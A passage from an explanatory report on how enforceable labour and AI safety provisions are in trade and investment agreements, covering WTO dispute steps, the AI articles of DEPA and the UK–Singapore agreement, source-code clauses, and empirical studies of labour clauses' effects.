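# Enforceability of AI safety provisions in trade and investment agreements

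## What makes a clause in a trade agreement enforceable?

A trade agreement is a treaty in which two or more governments promise to lower tariffs and other barriers to each other's goods and services. For about thirty years, governments have also used these treaties to make promises on other subjects, first workers' rights and the environment, and lately artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the AI promises are to talk and share information, though in some recent deals with the United States the partner country also promises to follow American restrictions on the sale of sensitive technology. AI safety provisions are the AI promises that aim to reduce the harm AI systems can do. They are too new to have much of a record, but the long record of labour clauses shows what enforcing a non-commercial promise involves.

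Labour clauses are found in regional trade agreements (agreements between two countries or a limited group) because they were kept out of the worldwide trade rules. In 1996 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers those rules, left labour standards to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. *The Evolution of Labour Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Marceau, Walker and Oeschger, 2023) describes how governments that wanted a link between trade and labour then wrote it into their regional agreements. They already had a model in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The ILO's *Labour provisions in G7 trade agreements* (2019) dates the first binding labour provision in a regional agreement to NAFTA in 1994.

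Whether a clause in a trade agreement is enforceable depends on three things that writers on the subject often treat as one: whether it creates a legal duty, whether a panel can rule on a breach, and whether the offending country can face consequences for a breach.

### One breach, step by step

Suppose country B has promised country A a tariff of no more than 5 per cent on bicycles, and then charges 20 per cent. A bicycle maker in A loses orders. Only governments can bring a WTO case, so the company complains to its own government. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, A's government first asks B for consultations. B has ten days to reply and thirty to start talking. If the two have not settled within sixty days of the request, A can ask for a panel, normally of three specialists who serve in a personal capacity.

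B can delay the panel by one meeting but cannot veto it. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit, must set up the panel by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless every member present, including A, agrees not to. The panel is then supposed to report within six months, or nine at most. If it finds a breach, it recommends that B bring its tariff back into compliance, and the members adopt the report within sixty days unless one side appeals or all members agree to reject it. B then gets a "reasonable period" to comply, which under the guideline should not exceed fifteen months.

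A can retaliate only after that period has run out. It must first negotiate over compensation, which B is free to refuse. After twenty days without a deal, A may ask for permission to suspend concessions, which means withdrawing tariff cuts or other trade benefits from B. The amount must match the harm that B's breach does to A. A should look for targets in the same sector before it turns to others, and must stop once B complies. A may not bypass this procedure by declaring a breach on its own authority. Suspending concessions puts pressure on B to change course, but B owes no damages for the orders the bicycle maker lost while the case was running.

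Indonesia reached the last stage in March 2026, in a dispute over European Union (EU) limits on palm oil in biofuels. It had won only in part, since the panel of January 2025 largely upheld the limits, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia seeks suspension of concessions against EU in palm oil dispute* (2026). OFI Magazine reported that Indonesia's trade minister said the EU had then missed a 24 February 2026 deadline to adjust its policy. Bahamas Trade Info's *Arbitrator to set level of trade suspension in Indonesia–EU palm oil biofuels* (2026) puts the sum at stake at US$2.8–5.6 billion a year. The EU disputed the amount and defended its handling of the ruling in a statement its diplomatic service published as *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026*. Its objection sent the matter to an arbitrator, and Indonesia could not suspend concessions during the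 arbitration.

Few disputes go that far. WITA's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2026) counts 631 government requests for consultations from 1995 to 2024, which led to 376 panels and 297 panel reports. Many cases end in a settlement, partly because of the prospect of a ruling.

A losing government can also stop a WTO ruling from being enforced by appealing it. Appeals go to a standing Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. It did so for the hundredth time in September 2026, as McLoone (2026) reported in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A ruling under appeal therefore never reaches the compliance stage. Governments had appealed "into the void" in this way 25 times by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for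 WTO* (2026). To avoid this, 61 members have set up an interim appeal process using arbitration and promised not to make such appeals against one another, as EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* explains. Regional agreements have their own panels, usually with no appeal stage, so the Appellate Body's paralysis does not affect them directly.

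### Four grades of clause

Suppose A and B have a regional trade agreement that includes a clause on labor, and B stops sending inspectors into its garment factories. How far A can pursue a complaint depends partly on the wording of that clause and partly on a separate provision, sometimes many chapters away, that defines which disputes a panel may hear.

| Grade | What it is | Where A's complaint ends |
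|---|---|---|
| Cooperative clause | The parties agree to talk, share information or "endeavour"; no panel can rule on it | In a committee, perhaps with an offer to train inspectors |
| Binding clause | A legal duty ("shall enforce"), whether or not anything follows a breach | At consultations, if no panel has jurisdiction |
| Arbitrable clause | A binding clause on which a panel under the agreement can rule | At the panel's report and the follow-up to it |
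| Sanctionable clause | An arbitrable clause whose breach can lead to a fine, a tariff or the loss of trade benefits | At a penalty, if B still does not comply |

Every sanctionable clause is also arbitrable, and every arbitrable clause is also binding, but not the other way round. In their 2010 labour agreement, New Zealand and Malaysia promised that neither "shall seek" a trade advantage by weakening its labour laws. The word "shall" expresses a duty, but Marceau and colleagues point out that the trade agreement's dispute procedure does not cover this promise. Clauses in the same chapter can also differ in enforceability. Under the 2006 agreement between the United States and Morocco, a panel can hear complaints about a failure to enforce domestic labour law, but no other complaints under the labour chapter.

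A clause's degree of enforceability can also change over time. When Viet Nam joined the trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP in 2018, its partners agreed in side letters not to seek to suspend benefits over labour breaches for the first three years. During that period, partners could still take Viet Nam to arbitration under the labour chapter, but in effect they could not penalise it for ignoring a ruling.

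Published classifications do not match these grades. *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026) counts labour commitments as legally binding only where the agreement has a dispute mechanism. That is too narrow under international law. As the ILO notes, a treaty binds its parties and they must carry it out in good faith, whether or not any body can rule on their compliance. Marceau and colleagues concede that "binding" dispute settlement has no agreed definition. A claim that "binding" clauses work or fail is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the last three rows of the table its author meant.

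### Who brings the complaint

In the tariff example, much of the enforcement depends on the bicycle maker, which knows what the breach costs, has a strong reason to press its government to act, and can supply the evidence. A also doesn't have to prove damage to win, because WTO rules presume that a breach harms the other side unless the accused government can show otherwise.

When B fails to inspect its garment factories, nobody in A has quite the same reason to press for a case as an exporter who loses money at customs. The workers who suffer are in B, where they cannot bring a case under the agreement or vote in A's elections. Clothing importers in A may gain from the lower prices, and would pay part of the tariffs if A reimposed them. Unions and rival manufacturers in A do have an interest, but tracing a lost job to a missed inspection abroad is harder than finding a loss on a customs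 invoice. A case over a polluted river in B would have even fewer supporters. A's government may well decide that good relations with B matter more than the case.

The usual wording also makes the case harder to prove. In US and Canadian agreements, a failure to enforce labour law is a breach only if it is sustained or recurring and affects trade. A therefore has to prove an effect on trade, which it could have taken for granted in the tariff dispute. The United States, Mexico and Canada reversed that burden of proof in the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020.

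Where no exporter is pressing for a dispute, governments have created partial substitutes. In the United States and Canada, unions and other members of the public can file a submission with an office in the labour ministry, which may accept it, investigate and recommend consultations. Under EU agreements, each side has an advisory group of business, labour and environmental representatives that can comment on how the agreement is working. According to the ILO, outside submissions have played a real part in starting disputes, though a government still decides whether to open one.

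### The American and the European model

The United States and the EU ask their partners for broadly similar labour standards, but they long differed over what should happen after a breach. *Sanctions or No Sanctions*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, describes this as a contrast between penalties and expert recommendations.

US practice began with NAFTA's side agreement on labour, which let panels hear disputes on only three subjects: workplace safety and health, child labour, and minimum wages. A panel could order a payment, and if the offending government still did not comply, the complainant could suspend tariff cuts up to the same amount. In most of its agreements of the early 2000s, the United States let panels hear disputes over only one labour duty, the duty to enforce domestic labour law effectively. Under a bipartisan deal between Congress and the administration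 in May 2007, the whole labour chapter was to come under the same procedures and remedies as the commercial chapters, so a breach of any labour duty could lead to sanctions. Canada took a similar approach but generally preferred fines to suspending trade concessions, partly because a tariff can serve as disguised protection and fall on one industry's exports.

The EU settled on its own model in its 2011 agreement with South Korea, which put labour and environmental commitments in a sustainable development chapter with a separate procedure. Ninety days after requesting consultations, either side could take the matter to a panel of experts, who would hear evidence and publish a report with recommendations. A joint committee would then monitor the government's response. The procedure included no fines or loss of tariff cuts, so the commitments were arbitrable but not sanctionable. The EU kept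 this design for about a decade, until it began adding penalties for the most serious breaches in 2022.

Authorities disagree on whether the experts' findings are binding. The ILO writes that panel reports under the agreements of G7 members, including the EU, generally contain a binding decision, while Marceau and colleagues call the EU panel report non-binding. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because without a penalty the report relies on publicity and diplomatic pressure either way.

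### How common labour clauses are

Governments signed 351 regional trade agreements between 1995 and 2021, and 102 of them have labour clauses, according to the ILO data that Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso use. Most of those 102 include a high-income country. Labour clauses appear in 73 of the 186 agreements between a high-income and a poorer country, but in only 16 of the 128 among poorer countries.

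Of the 102 agreements, 79 have some kind of dispute mechanism for labour. Fewer than 79 allow sanctions, but the count doesn't show how many. The ILO counts an agreement if it has any one of 24 items, which range from the choice of chapter that governs labour disputes, through the use of outside panels, to fines and the suspension of benefits. The 79 therefore include both EU agreements of the 2011 type, where a dispute ends in an expert report, and American agreements where it can end in tariffs.

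### Rights in law and rights in practice

Even if a panel can enforce a clause, conditions in factories may not change. Researchers therefore distinguish rights in law, which a country's statutes grant, from rights in practice, which people there can exercise. For example, a country might have an excellent inspection law but no inspectors to carry it out.

Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso use CIRIGHTS, a database that scores countries on subjects such as collective bargaining, forced labour and working hours. Each subject gets one score for law and one for practice, both from 0 to 2. For the legal score, coders compare a country's statutes with ILO standards. A country that meets all the relevant standards gets 2, and one that misses three or more gets 0. For the practical score, coders apply the same scale and use the US State Department's annual human rights reports to judge whether the authorities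 uphold the standards. Across the developing countries in the study, the total averages 8.9 in law and 4.6 in practice, out of a possible 14. The practical score was higher than the legal score in only 28 of 3,081 yearly observations.

The difference affects enforcement because a foreign government can read a new statute in an afternoon, but it needs witnesses, inspection records and evidence of a pattern over several years to show that officials neglect it. The accused country holds much of that evidence.

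### Export controls and investment treaties

An export control is a national rule that forbids the sale abroad of sensitive goods, software or technology, such as weapons and, more recently, advanced computer chips, or allows it only under licence. The exporter applies to its own government, which considers the item, the destination and the likely user. A firm that ships without a licence faces punishment under national law, and no trade panel is involved. A trade agreement becomes relevant when country B promises to match country A's controls, a promise called an alignment clause here. If a trader in B then smuggles chips, the trader has broken B's law. If B never adopts the matching rule, or does not police it, B has broken its promise to A, and the four grades apply to that promise as to any other. B's exporters have a commercial reason to oppose the clause because they lose sales under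 the controls, while A's exporters, who are already bound, want their competitors in B bound too.

Investment treaties protect foreign investors, typically against unfair treatment and expropriation without compensation. They can stand alone or form a chapter of a trade agreement. Many let an investor claim damages from the host government through investor-state arbitration. Marceau and colleagues note, for instance, that the 2004 agreement between Panama and Taiwan lets an investor choose among several sets of international arbitration rules. Investors do not need their own government to take up the case, and the tribunal can award money for past losses, which a WTO panel cannot. Workers in an investor's factory and people who live near it generally have no equivalent claim against the investor.

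## What do trade agreements say about AI, and how binding is it?

Under the AI articles in recent digital trade agreements, governments mostly agree to make an effort and to share what they learn. Firmer duties that affect AI appear in nearby articles on data and source code, which seldom mention AI. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry made much the same distinction in *Singapore and the UK sign a Digital Economy Agreement* (2022), which lists "binding disciplines" on data flows and "cooperative elements" in areas such as AI.

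### The AI articles

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), a stand-alone agreement on digital trade. Korea joined in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026, and MTI's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)* lists eight more applicants, including China and Canada. DEPA's AI article may therefore apply well beyond the three small economies that drafted it.

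That article, number 8.2 in MTI's *Text of the DEPA*, has four paragraphs. In the first two, the parties only "recognise" and "acknowledge" such things as the importance of AI governance frameworks and the benefits of aligning them across borders. The third contains the main promise, that the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for the "trusted, safe and responsible use" of AI. Under the fourth, they "shall endeavour to take into consideration" international principles such as transparency and fairness when they adopt those frameworks.

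The clause's wording looks cooperative, but the agreement's dispute rules make it harder to classify. Those rules apply to the whole agreement except four articles listed in an annex, which cover equal treatment of digital products, products that use cryptography, cross-border data transfers, and the location of computing facilities. The AI article is not one of the four, so the founders left it open to arbitration while exempting some of the subjects that matter most to digital businesses.

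If party B has no AI framework, party A can complain and, if consultations fail, ask for an arbitral tribunal on much the same timetable as at the WTO. B cannot block the tribunal by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, because the WTO's Director-General can then fill the seat. The tribunal would have to decide whether B had failed to *endeavour to promote the adoption* of a framework. B might offer a consultation paper and a conference programme as evidence that it had tried. It would probably win, since a government can try and fail without breaking a promise to try. In practice, then, the article is close to a cooperation provision, even though it is open to arbitration. A would have its best chance against a government that had done nothing or had worked against such frameworks.

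Some plainer duties elsewhere in the DEPA do apply to AI. Each party "shall ensure" prompt publication of its laws and regulations on any matter the agreement covers, so keeping AI regulations secret would be a clearer breach than having none. Each party must also answer other parties' questions about its existing or proposed measures and report on its progress at every meeting of the joint committee.

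The UK and Singapore wrote their AI article into their existing trade agreement. Under Article 8.61-R of the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), they "shall endeavour, where appropriate" to develop frameworks for the safe and responsible development and use of AI. The words "where appropriate" give each government a further reason not to act. Risk-based regulation appears only in a list of things whose importance the parties "recognise", and the list ties it to industry-led standards. Cooperation "may include" exchanging experience of enforcement, or work on bias and algorithmic transparency. The AI article does not exclude dispute settlement, so whether a panel can hear a complaint depends on the dispute chapter of the wider trade agreement. A complainant would in any case face the same difficulty as under the DEPA.

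The negotiators knew how to write a duty to regulate, since they wrote one for junk email, but they did not write one for AI. Each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" that let people stop unsolicited commercial messages or that require their consent, and "shall provide recourse" against suppliers who ignore those measures. The provisions on personal data and consumer protection use similar language.

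| Clause | Operative words | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DEPA, AI | "shall endeavour to promote" | Arbitrable in form, cooperative in effect |
| UK–Singapore, AI | "shall endeavour, where appropriate" | Cooperative in effect; access to a panel depends on the wider agreement |
| UK–Singapore, junk email | "shall adopt or maintain measures" | Binding at least |
| UK–Singapore, data transfers | "Neither Party shall prohibit or restrict" | Binding at least, with an exception for public policy |
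| ASEAN framework agreement, AI | Text unpublished in mid-November 2026 | Open |

The last row covers the newest and largest of these agreements, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. It takes effect 180 days after signing, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which kicks in from early*, which would be 13 May 2027. CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact, laying foundation* reports that the agreement covers AI and the protection of source code. It also quotes Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, on the exceptions the agreement allows for members with concerns about privacy, business confidentiality or national security.

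Press coverage describes the ASEAN agreement as legally binding, but individual clauses in a binding agreement may require little. The DEPA is also a treaty, and its AI article requires very little. How much the ASEAN agreement requires on AI will depend on its wording, and 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, found that no source had published the text by 15 November. The best clue is the negotiating mandate, ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), which placed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics" and aimed to create mechanisms for regulatory cooperation. The mandate suggests a cooperative clause, though negotiators may have gone further in the three years that followed.

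An agreement can also be published before it is binding. The European Union and Singapore's *Agreement on digital trade* (2024) was published in August 2024 with a notice on its cover page that it would bind the parties only once each had completed its internal procedures.

### How much of this concerns safety

The AI articles in DEPA and the UK–Singapore agreement contain very little about safety. Neither requires developers to test AI systems before release, manage known risks or report serious incidents, which are measures a government might impose to reduce harm from AI. Both articles include "safe" in a list of adjectives without defining it. The UK–Singapore text does mention "test-bedding", but in a list of commercial opportunities, alongside deployment and investment.

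The UK–Singapore agreement comes closest to a safety duty in its cybersecurity article, under which each party "shall encourage" companies to use risk-based approaches to manage cyber risks and to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. This duty is weak because it only requires encouragement, but it does name the activities to be encouraged. The AI article has no similar provision for models that behave dangerously.

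The stated purpose of both articles is largely commercial. The DEPA parties want aligned frameworks to "facilitate, as far as possible, the adoption and use of AI technologies" in one another's markets. A company that sells an AI product in Chile and Singapore saves money if it can satisfy both regulators with the same paperwork. Alignment need not work against safety, because governments could align on strict rules, but the text sets no minimum and voluntary principles would satisfy it.

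Labour clauses have an advantage over AI provisions because their drafters could refer to ILO standards, and a panel can compare a country's statutes with those standards. Governments have not yet agreed on a standard for safe AI that a trade agreement could use in the same way. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) observes that AI has nothing comparable to the environmental treaties that more than 190 countries have signed.

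### Source-code clauses

A source-code clause bans governments from demanding a program's source code, the text that programmers write and computers run, as a condition of selling in their market. The ban protects software companies from governments that would let the code reach a local competitor.

Article 8.61-K of the UK–Singapore agreement is typical of the firm wording. Neither party "shall require the transfer of, or access to, source code" belonging to a company of the other party as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and it is not softened by the word "endeavour". As with the illegal tariff on bicycles, a company that stands to lose money has a reason to press for a case.

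Suppose a UK law required AI developers to deposit their source code with a regulator before their systems could go on sale. For a Singaporean developer, that would make access to the code a condition of sale, which the first paragraph forbids. The UK would have to rely on an exception, and the agreement has a wide one. It lets a regulator, a court or a designated conformity assessment body (an organisation that certifies products against a standard) require a company to preserve its code and make it available for purposes including investigations, inspections, examinations and "the monitoring of compliance with codes of conduct and other standards". The authority must guard against leaks.

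It is arguable whether the exception would protect the law. The UK could argue that the deposit is an inspection. Singapore could answer that the ban is meant to prevent exactly this kind of demand, made of every developer before every sale, and that an interpretation allowing it would leave the ban with no effect. The agreement's general exceptions, which apply to the whole digital section, would give the UK a second defence.

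The United States and Malaysia wrote a narrower exception into Article 3.4 of their 2025 agreement, one of the reciprocal trade agreements in which partners accept policy commitments in exchange for a ceiling on US tariffs. Malaysia may not make access to source code a condition of doing business, but its authorities can obtain code for a specific investigation. If an American company's medical chatbot gave patients dangerous advice, a Malaysian regulator could investigate the product and demand the code. A rule that every developer must submit its code before release would be much harder to defend, because there would be no specific investigation yet. Routine audits are an intermediate case. The UK–Singapore text expressly allows authorities to monitor compliance with standards, but under Article 3.4 a regulator would have to explain why an audit counted as a specific investigation.

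Critics object most to the effect on rules that apply before any harm has occurred. A regulator may want to know how a developer filtered its training data or whether it built in a hidden function, and the source code can show this when the finished product cannot. Investigating after an incident is too late to prevent the harm. Critics also worry that a ministry may drop a proposal before any panel considers it, because its lawyers cannot promise that an exception applies. They also consider the agreements lopsided, because governments firmly commit not to look at code but promise only to try to make AI safe.

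Defenders reply that the clauses restrict only demands for source code. A government can still require a developer to submit test results, document known risks and report incidents, or let officials run their own tests on a system before it goes on sale. Defenders also argue that companies will keep their products out of a market where the state can take their code, and that a regulator with a real suspicion can still get the code.

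The defenders' point is especially strong for large AI models. How such a model behaves depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the UK–Singapore article mentions neither weights nor training data. Programmers do not write the weights, so a developer's argument that they are an algorithm expressed in source code would look strained. A government would therefore have room to test models before release under either agreement. It would have less room to make routine reading of code part of the test, and less under Article 3.4 than under the UK–Singapore text.

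### What the indexes count

Khorana and Mahate provide the broadest recent survey of how firm such rules are. They examine 16 agreements involving 50 countries for provisions in five domains: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. They argue that these domains matter because AI systems need large amounts of data and computing power. Safety is not among the five, and the survey does not score the AI articles themselves. The firm duties it records in the New Zealand-UK agreement, for example, concern personal data, data transfers and open government data.

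Each provision gets separate scores of one to five for its structure (from a footnote up to its own chapter), its location (from a side agreement up to a dedicated section of the main text), and the strength of its wording. An agreement can score up to 75 across the five domains, but the average is 30 and the median 40. All 16 agreements cover data flows and 12 cover privacy, while only four cover open government data and one covers data infrastructure. The agreements differ most in the strength of their wording, and governments have been quicker to put a subject into the main text than to accept a firm duty on it.

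Some "shall" clauses are also weaker than they look. Khorana and Mahate cite the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among Asian and Pacific countries. It forbids members to block data transfers unless a legitimate public policy makes the restriction necessary. A footnote lets the member imposing the restriction decide whether it is necessary, so a complainant would struggle to win a case against that member.

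The index shows how prominent a provision is better than it shows what happens after a breach. Ten of the fifteen points for each domain depend on where the provision sits in the agreement. A "recognition" in its own article within a dedicated section earns ten points, one more than a firm duty in the sub-article of a side agreement. The top mark for wording goes to an obligation that is "hard law, enforceable", which does not separate the existence of a duty from a panel's power to rule on it.

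Khorana and Mahate also make some scoring mistakes. They quote the UK–Singapore agreement as saying that each party "shall ensure" that government data is open, but the actual wording is "shall endeavour to ensure". They quote the DEPA's open-data promise correctly as "shall endeavour" but give it five points, although their scale allows only four for that wording. At least two of the four agreements behind their perfect average for open government data therefore score a point too high. These mistakes don't change the broad pattern, but small differences between agreements do not mean much.

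### Do soft AI provisions increase trade?

Sisto and van der Marel (2025), in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, tested whether AI provisions increase trade. They used TAPED, a database of digital provisions in more than 430 trade agreements, and selected 22 types of provision that they considered relevant to AI. They found 537 such provisions in 137 agreements. TAPED classes 324 of them as hard, meaning that they create a duty which another party can enforce through the agreement's dispute procedure, and 213, or 40 per cent, as soft. TAPED counts a promise that a party "shall endeavour" to do something as soft, whereas Khorana and Mahate's scale treats the same words as a "strong commitment" worth four points out of five.

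Few of the 537 provisions are about AI as such.

| Group | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duties on digital goods | 97 | 0 |
| Data protection | 84 | 106 |
| Data flows | 30 | 28 |
| New data and AI issues | 13 | 51 |
| Intellectual property, including source code | 100 | 28 |

Only one of the 22 types is an article on AI. It belongs to the group of 64 provisions on new issues, which also covers online government procurement, competition policy, technical standards and open data. Customs duties, data protection and intellectual property make up 415 of the 537 provisions.

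Sisto and van der Marel estimated the effect on trade with a gravity model, the standard tool for this purpose. Gravity models are based on the observation that large economies close to each other trade the most, and are used to test whether an agreement adds to that trade. Their version follows each pair of countries from 2000 to 2020. It controls for anything that raised or lowered all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, and it allows each pair its own trend. It measures exports in sectors where many firms use AI, according to a 2021 European survey. These sectors range from information technology, where 28 per cent of firms used AI, to real estate and wood products, at 7 per cent. An agreement's "depth" is the number of AI-related provisions it has, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

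At full depth, hard provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade in these sectors, and soft provisions with about 12 per cent more. The hard provisions that seemed to matter were those on customs duties and data protection, and the soft ones were those on data flows and on new data and AI issues. In an alternative model that covers all sectors and weights each by its use of AI, the effect was about 13 per cent for hard provisions and 8.5 per cent for soft ones, with stronger statistical support.

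There are reasons to doubt the striking near-tie between hard and soft provisions. If the provisions had no effect, chance would still produce estimates as large as the main ones about 5 per cent of the time for hard provisions and 7 per cent for soft ones. Neither estimate was statistically significant once Sisto and van der Marel allowed for delayed effects. They also ran a placebo test, which checks whether trade was already higher four years before the provisions applied. They report no such effect in the text, but their table shows one for hard provisions, significant at the same 10 per cent level as the main results. That would fit a selection effect, in which countries whose trade is already growing sign deeper agreements. Agreements with many hard provisions on data protection also tend to have many soft ones, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

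These results cannot isolate the effect of a ban on demanding source code, because Sisto and van der Marel group source-code clauses with copyright, patents and trade secrets. The group as a whole had no significant effect in the main estimates. When they entered the group's hard and soft provisions together, the hard ones were associated with more trade and the soft ones with less.

Even if the 12 per cent is right, it measures exports, not whether any government tested a model or kept a dangerous product off its market. The data also end in 2020, before the UK and Singapore signed their agreement. Sisto and van der Marel suggest that soft provisions work by making regulations easier to coordinate. When two countries adopt the same technical standard, exporters in both gain, so neither government needs the threat of a penalty to keep its word. A rule that delays a profitable product until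 it passes a safety test imposes a cost on the firm that obeys it. In that respect it is more like a rule that makes a factory owner pay for inspections or a shorter working day than like a shared technical standard.

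## Do labour clauses without sanctions improve workers' rights?

Governments have accepted labour clauses in trade agreements since the 1990s, so researchers can compare countries that signed them with countries that didn't. Raess reviewed this research in *Evidence on the impact of labor provisions in preferential trade agreements* and concluded that studies generally find no impact on labour standards. Some recent studies find better labour laws, mostly where an agreement has a dispute procedure, but there is little evidence that workers can exercise their rights more freely as a result. It is harder to say whether sanctions make the difference, because none of the main studies compares clauses that can lead to a penalty with clauses that can lead only to a panel's report.

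### Coercion and persuasion

The belief that only clauses with penalties work comes in large part from research on torture and political killings. *Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2005) divided trade agreements into two groups. "Hard" agreements made trade or aid benefits conditional on respect for human rights. "Soft" agreements mentioned human rights, but the benefits continued whatever the government did.

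She argued that governments usually gain something from repression, such as a firmer hold on power, so outsiders who want to persuade them to stop have to change what leaders want. This takes years, requires repeated access to the people responsible, and has to start again when new leaders take over. Coercion only has to ensure that leaders lose more from repression than they gain.

Hafner-Burton tested this on 177 states between 1972 and 2002. Her main measure was a repression score from 1 to 5, based on Amnesty International's annual reports. States in hard agreements had lower scores the following year, after allowing for their previous score, democracy, income, trade and several other factors. For a state at level 4, the second worst, the chance of improving within a year was 51 per cent with a hard agreement and 44 per cent without one. Soft agreements had no statistically significant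 effect.

Yet the two estimates were almost the same size, at −0.255 for hard agreements and −0.265 for soft ones, where a negative number means less repression. The hard estimate was more precise, with a standard error (how far an estimate typically strays by chance) of 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the soft one. An estimate normally counts as significant if its size is at least about twice its standard error, so the hard estimate was narrowly significant and the soft one was not. Soft agreements were also only half as common in the data, which makes their effect harder to detect. The hard estimate was somewhat larger in most of her alternative tests, but the main result does not show that soft agreements achieved less.

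The result is also hard to apply to labour clauses, because few of them give a complaining government as much leverage as the European Community, the EU's forerunner, had in many of the hard agreements. The Community could withhold aid as well as market access. In 1995 it resumed payments to Rwanda only after the government agreed to prosecute those responsible for a massacre of refugees.

A more basic objection, raised by Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited*, is that a government that expects its partners to enforce a hard clause may sign only if it already intends to respect human rights. Its record would then have improved without the agreement. This selection effect can also work in the opposite direction. If rich countries demand the strictest clauses from partners with the worst records, strict clauses will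 look less effective than they are.

### Cooperation on trade union rights

In *Do PTAs including labor provisions reduce collective labor rights violations?*, Sari, Raess and Kucera (2016) made the case for cooperation. A labour ministry may fail to inspect factories because it lacks staff or expertise, which a panel ruling does not provide. Tariffs imposed as a sanction also hurt the country that imposes them. A richer partner can instead train inspectors and help draft laws, and regular meetings put the other government's reputation at stake.

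The United States pledged more than $142 million to such programmes for 2005–2010 under its agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. The American union federation AFL-CIO credits them with 34 new unions and the reinstatement of more than 1,000 wrongly dismissed workers, although serious violations continued.

Sari and colleagues tested whether cooperation made a difference more widely by following 132 countries, nearly all of them developing, at four points between 2000 and 2012. They scored violations of the rights to form unions and bargain collectively from 0 to 10, with separate scores for law and practice. They then counted each country's agreements that provided for cooperation on those rights, and compared each country with itself over time.

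Each additional agreement with labour cooperation covering union rights was associated with a fall of 0.126 points in violations in law (standard error 0.054). This is small compared with the standard deviation of 2.7, a measure of how widely countries' scores spread. The fall in violations in practice was 0.081 points (standard error 0.072), too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When the count included all agreements with labour cooperation, whether or not it covered union rights, the association with violations in law was no longer statistically significant.

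They suggest three reasons why practice did not measurably improve. Reports contain less information about practice than about law. The index counts dismissing one union member and dismissing a hundred as the same violation. Practice may also lag behind the law, since officials have to change how they work after parliament changes it.

The same study also examined agreements that let arbitrators rule on union rights and allowed sanctions for a breach. Each additional agreement of this kind was associated with a legal violations score 0.315 points lower (0.133), again with no significant change in practice. To reduce the selection effect, Sari and colleagues then compared only countries with similar income, trade and political systems. The cooperation estimate fell to 0.105 and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The sanctions estimate fell to 0.203 and was not significant even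 at that level.

They estimated the effect of cooperation with more certainty and concluded that it gave the stronger results, but the estimated effect of sanction-backed agreements was about twice as large. The two categories also overlap, because American agreements usually provide for both cooperation and sanctions. The cooperation result is therefore weak evidence of what a clause achieves without sanctions.

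Comparing EU and US agreements comes closer to answering that question, because EU labour chapters generally carried no sanctions until 2022. *How do labour provisions in trade agreements affect decent work?* (Kareem, 2024) studied 125 partner countries and found that EU provisions reduced violations of workers' rights while US provisions did not. In their literature review, Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso add that Kareem's data cover 2012 to 2015 and that the EU's advantage was in law, while violations in practice rose under both kinds of agreement.

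Kareem's result is the best evidence in this group that a clause with no penalty behind it can improve the law. But it comes from comparing two trading powers that differ in many other ways, including their choice of partners and their aid programmes, and four years is a short time to see a labour law take effect.

### Measuring the depth of a clause

Counting agreements treats long and short labour chapters alike. Chile's 2007 agreement with Japan contains a single promise of labour cooperation, to promote public awareness of labour laws. Its earlier agreement with the EU provides for committees, consultation with civil society and regular meetings to review progress. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso therefore measured the depth of 105 developing countries' labour commitments from 1995 to 2021.

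Besides the 24 dispute-settlement items, the ILO data they use list 39 kinds of obligation and 12 kinds of monitoring and cooperation. For each category they took the country's most detailed agreement and divided its number of items by the maximum. This gives three scores between 0 and 1, which can be written O, C and D. They combined them as follows:

- soft depth = (O + C) / 2, if none of the country's agreements has any dispute item
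- hard depth = (O + C + D) / 3, if at least one does

Suppose a country's only agreement with a labour clause has 6 of the 39 obligations and 2 of the 12 cooperation items. Its soft depth is (0.15 + 0.17) / 2, or 0.16. It then signs a second agreement with 20 obligations, 6 cooperation items and 8 dispute items. Its hard depth becomes (0.51 + 0.50 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.45, and its soft depth drops to zero, because no country can have both hard and soft depth.

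Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso use each country's deepest agreement because a country can't easily run one set of labour laws for exports to Japan and another for exports to the EU. Its strictest commitment is likely to set the standard for everyone. They got the same pattern of results when they averaged across agreements instead.

### The selection effect and the instrument

A simple comparison over time showed no significant link between hard depth and rights in law. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso suspected that the selection effect was hiding a link, because rich countries press for strict clauses where protection is weakest. They therefore used an instrument, something that makes a country more likely to accept a labour clause but has no other connection with its labour rights.

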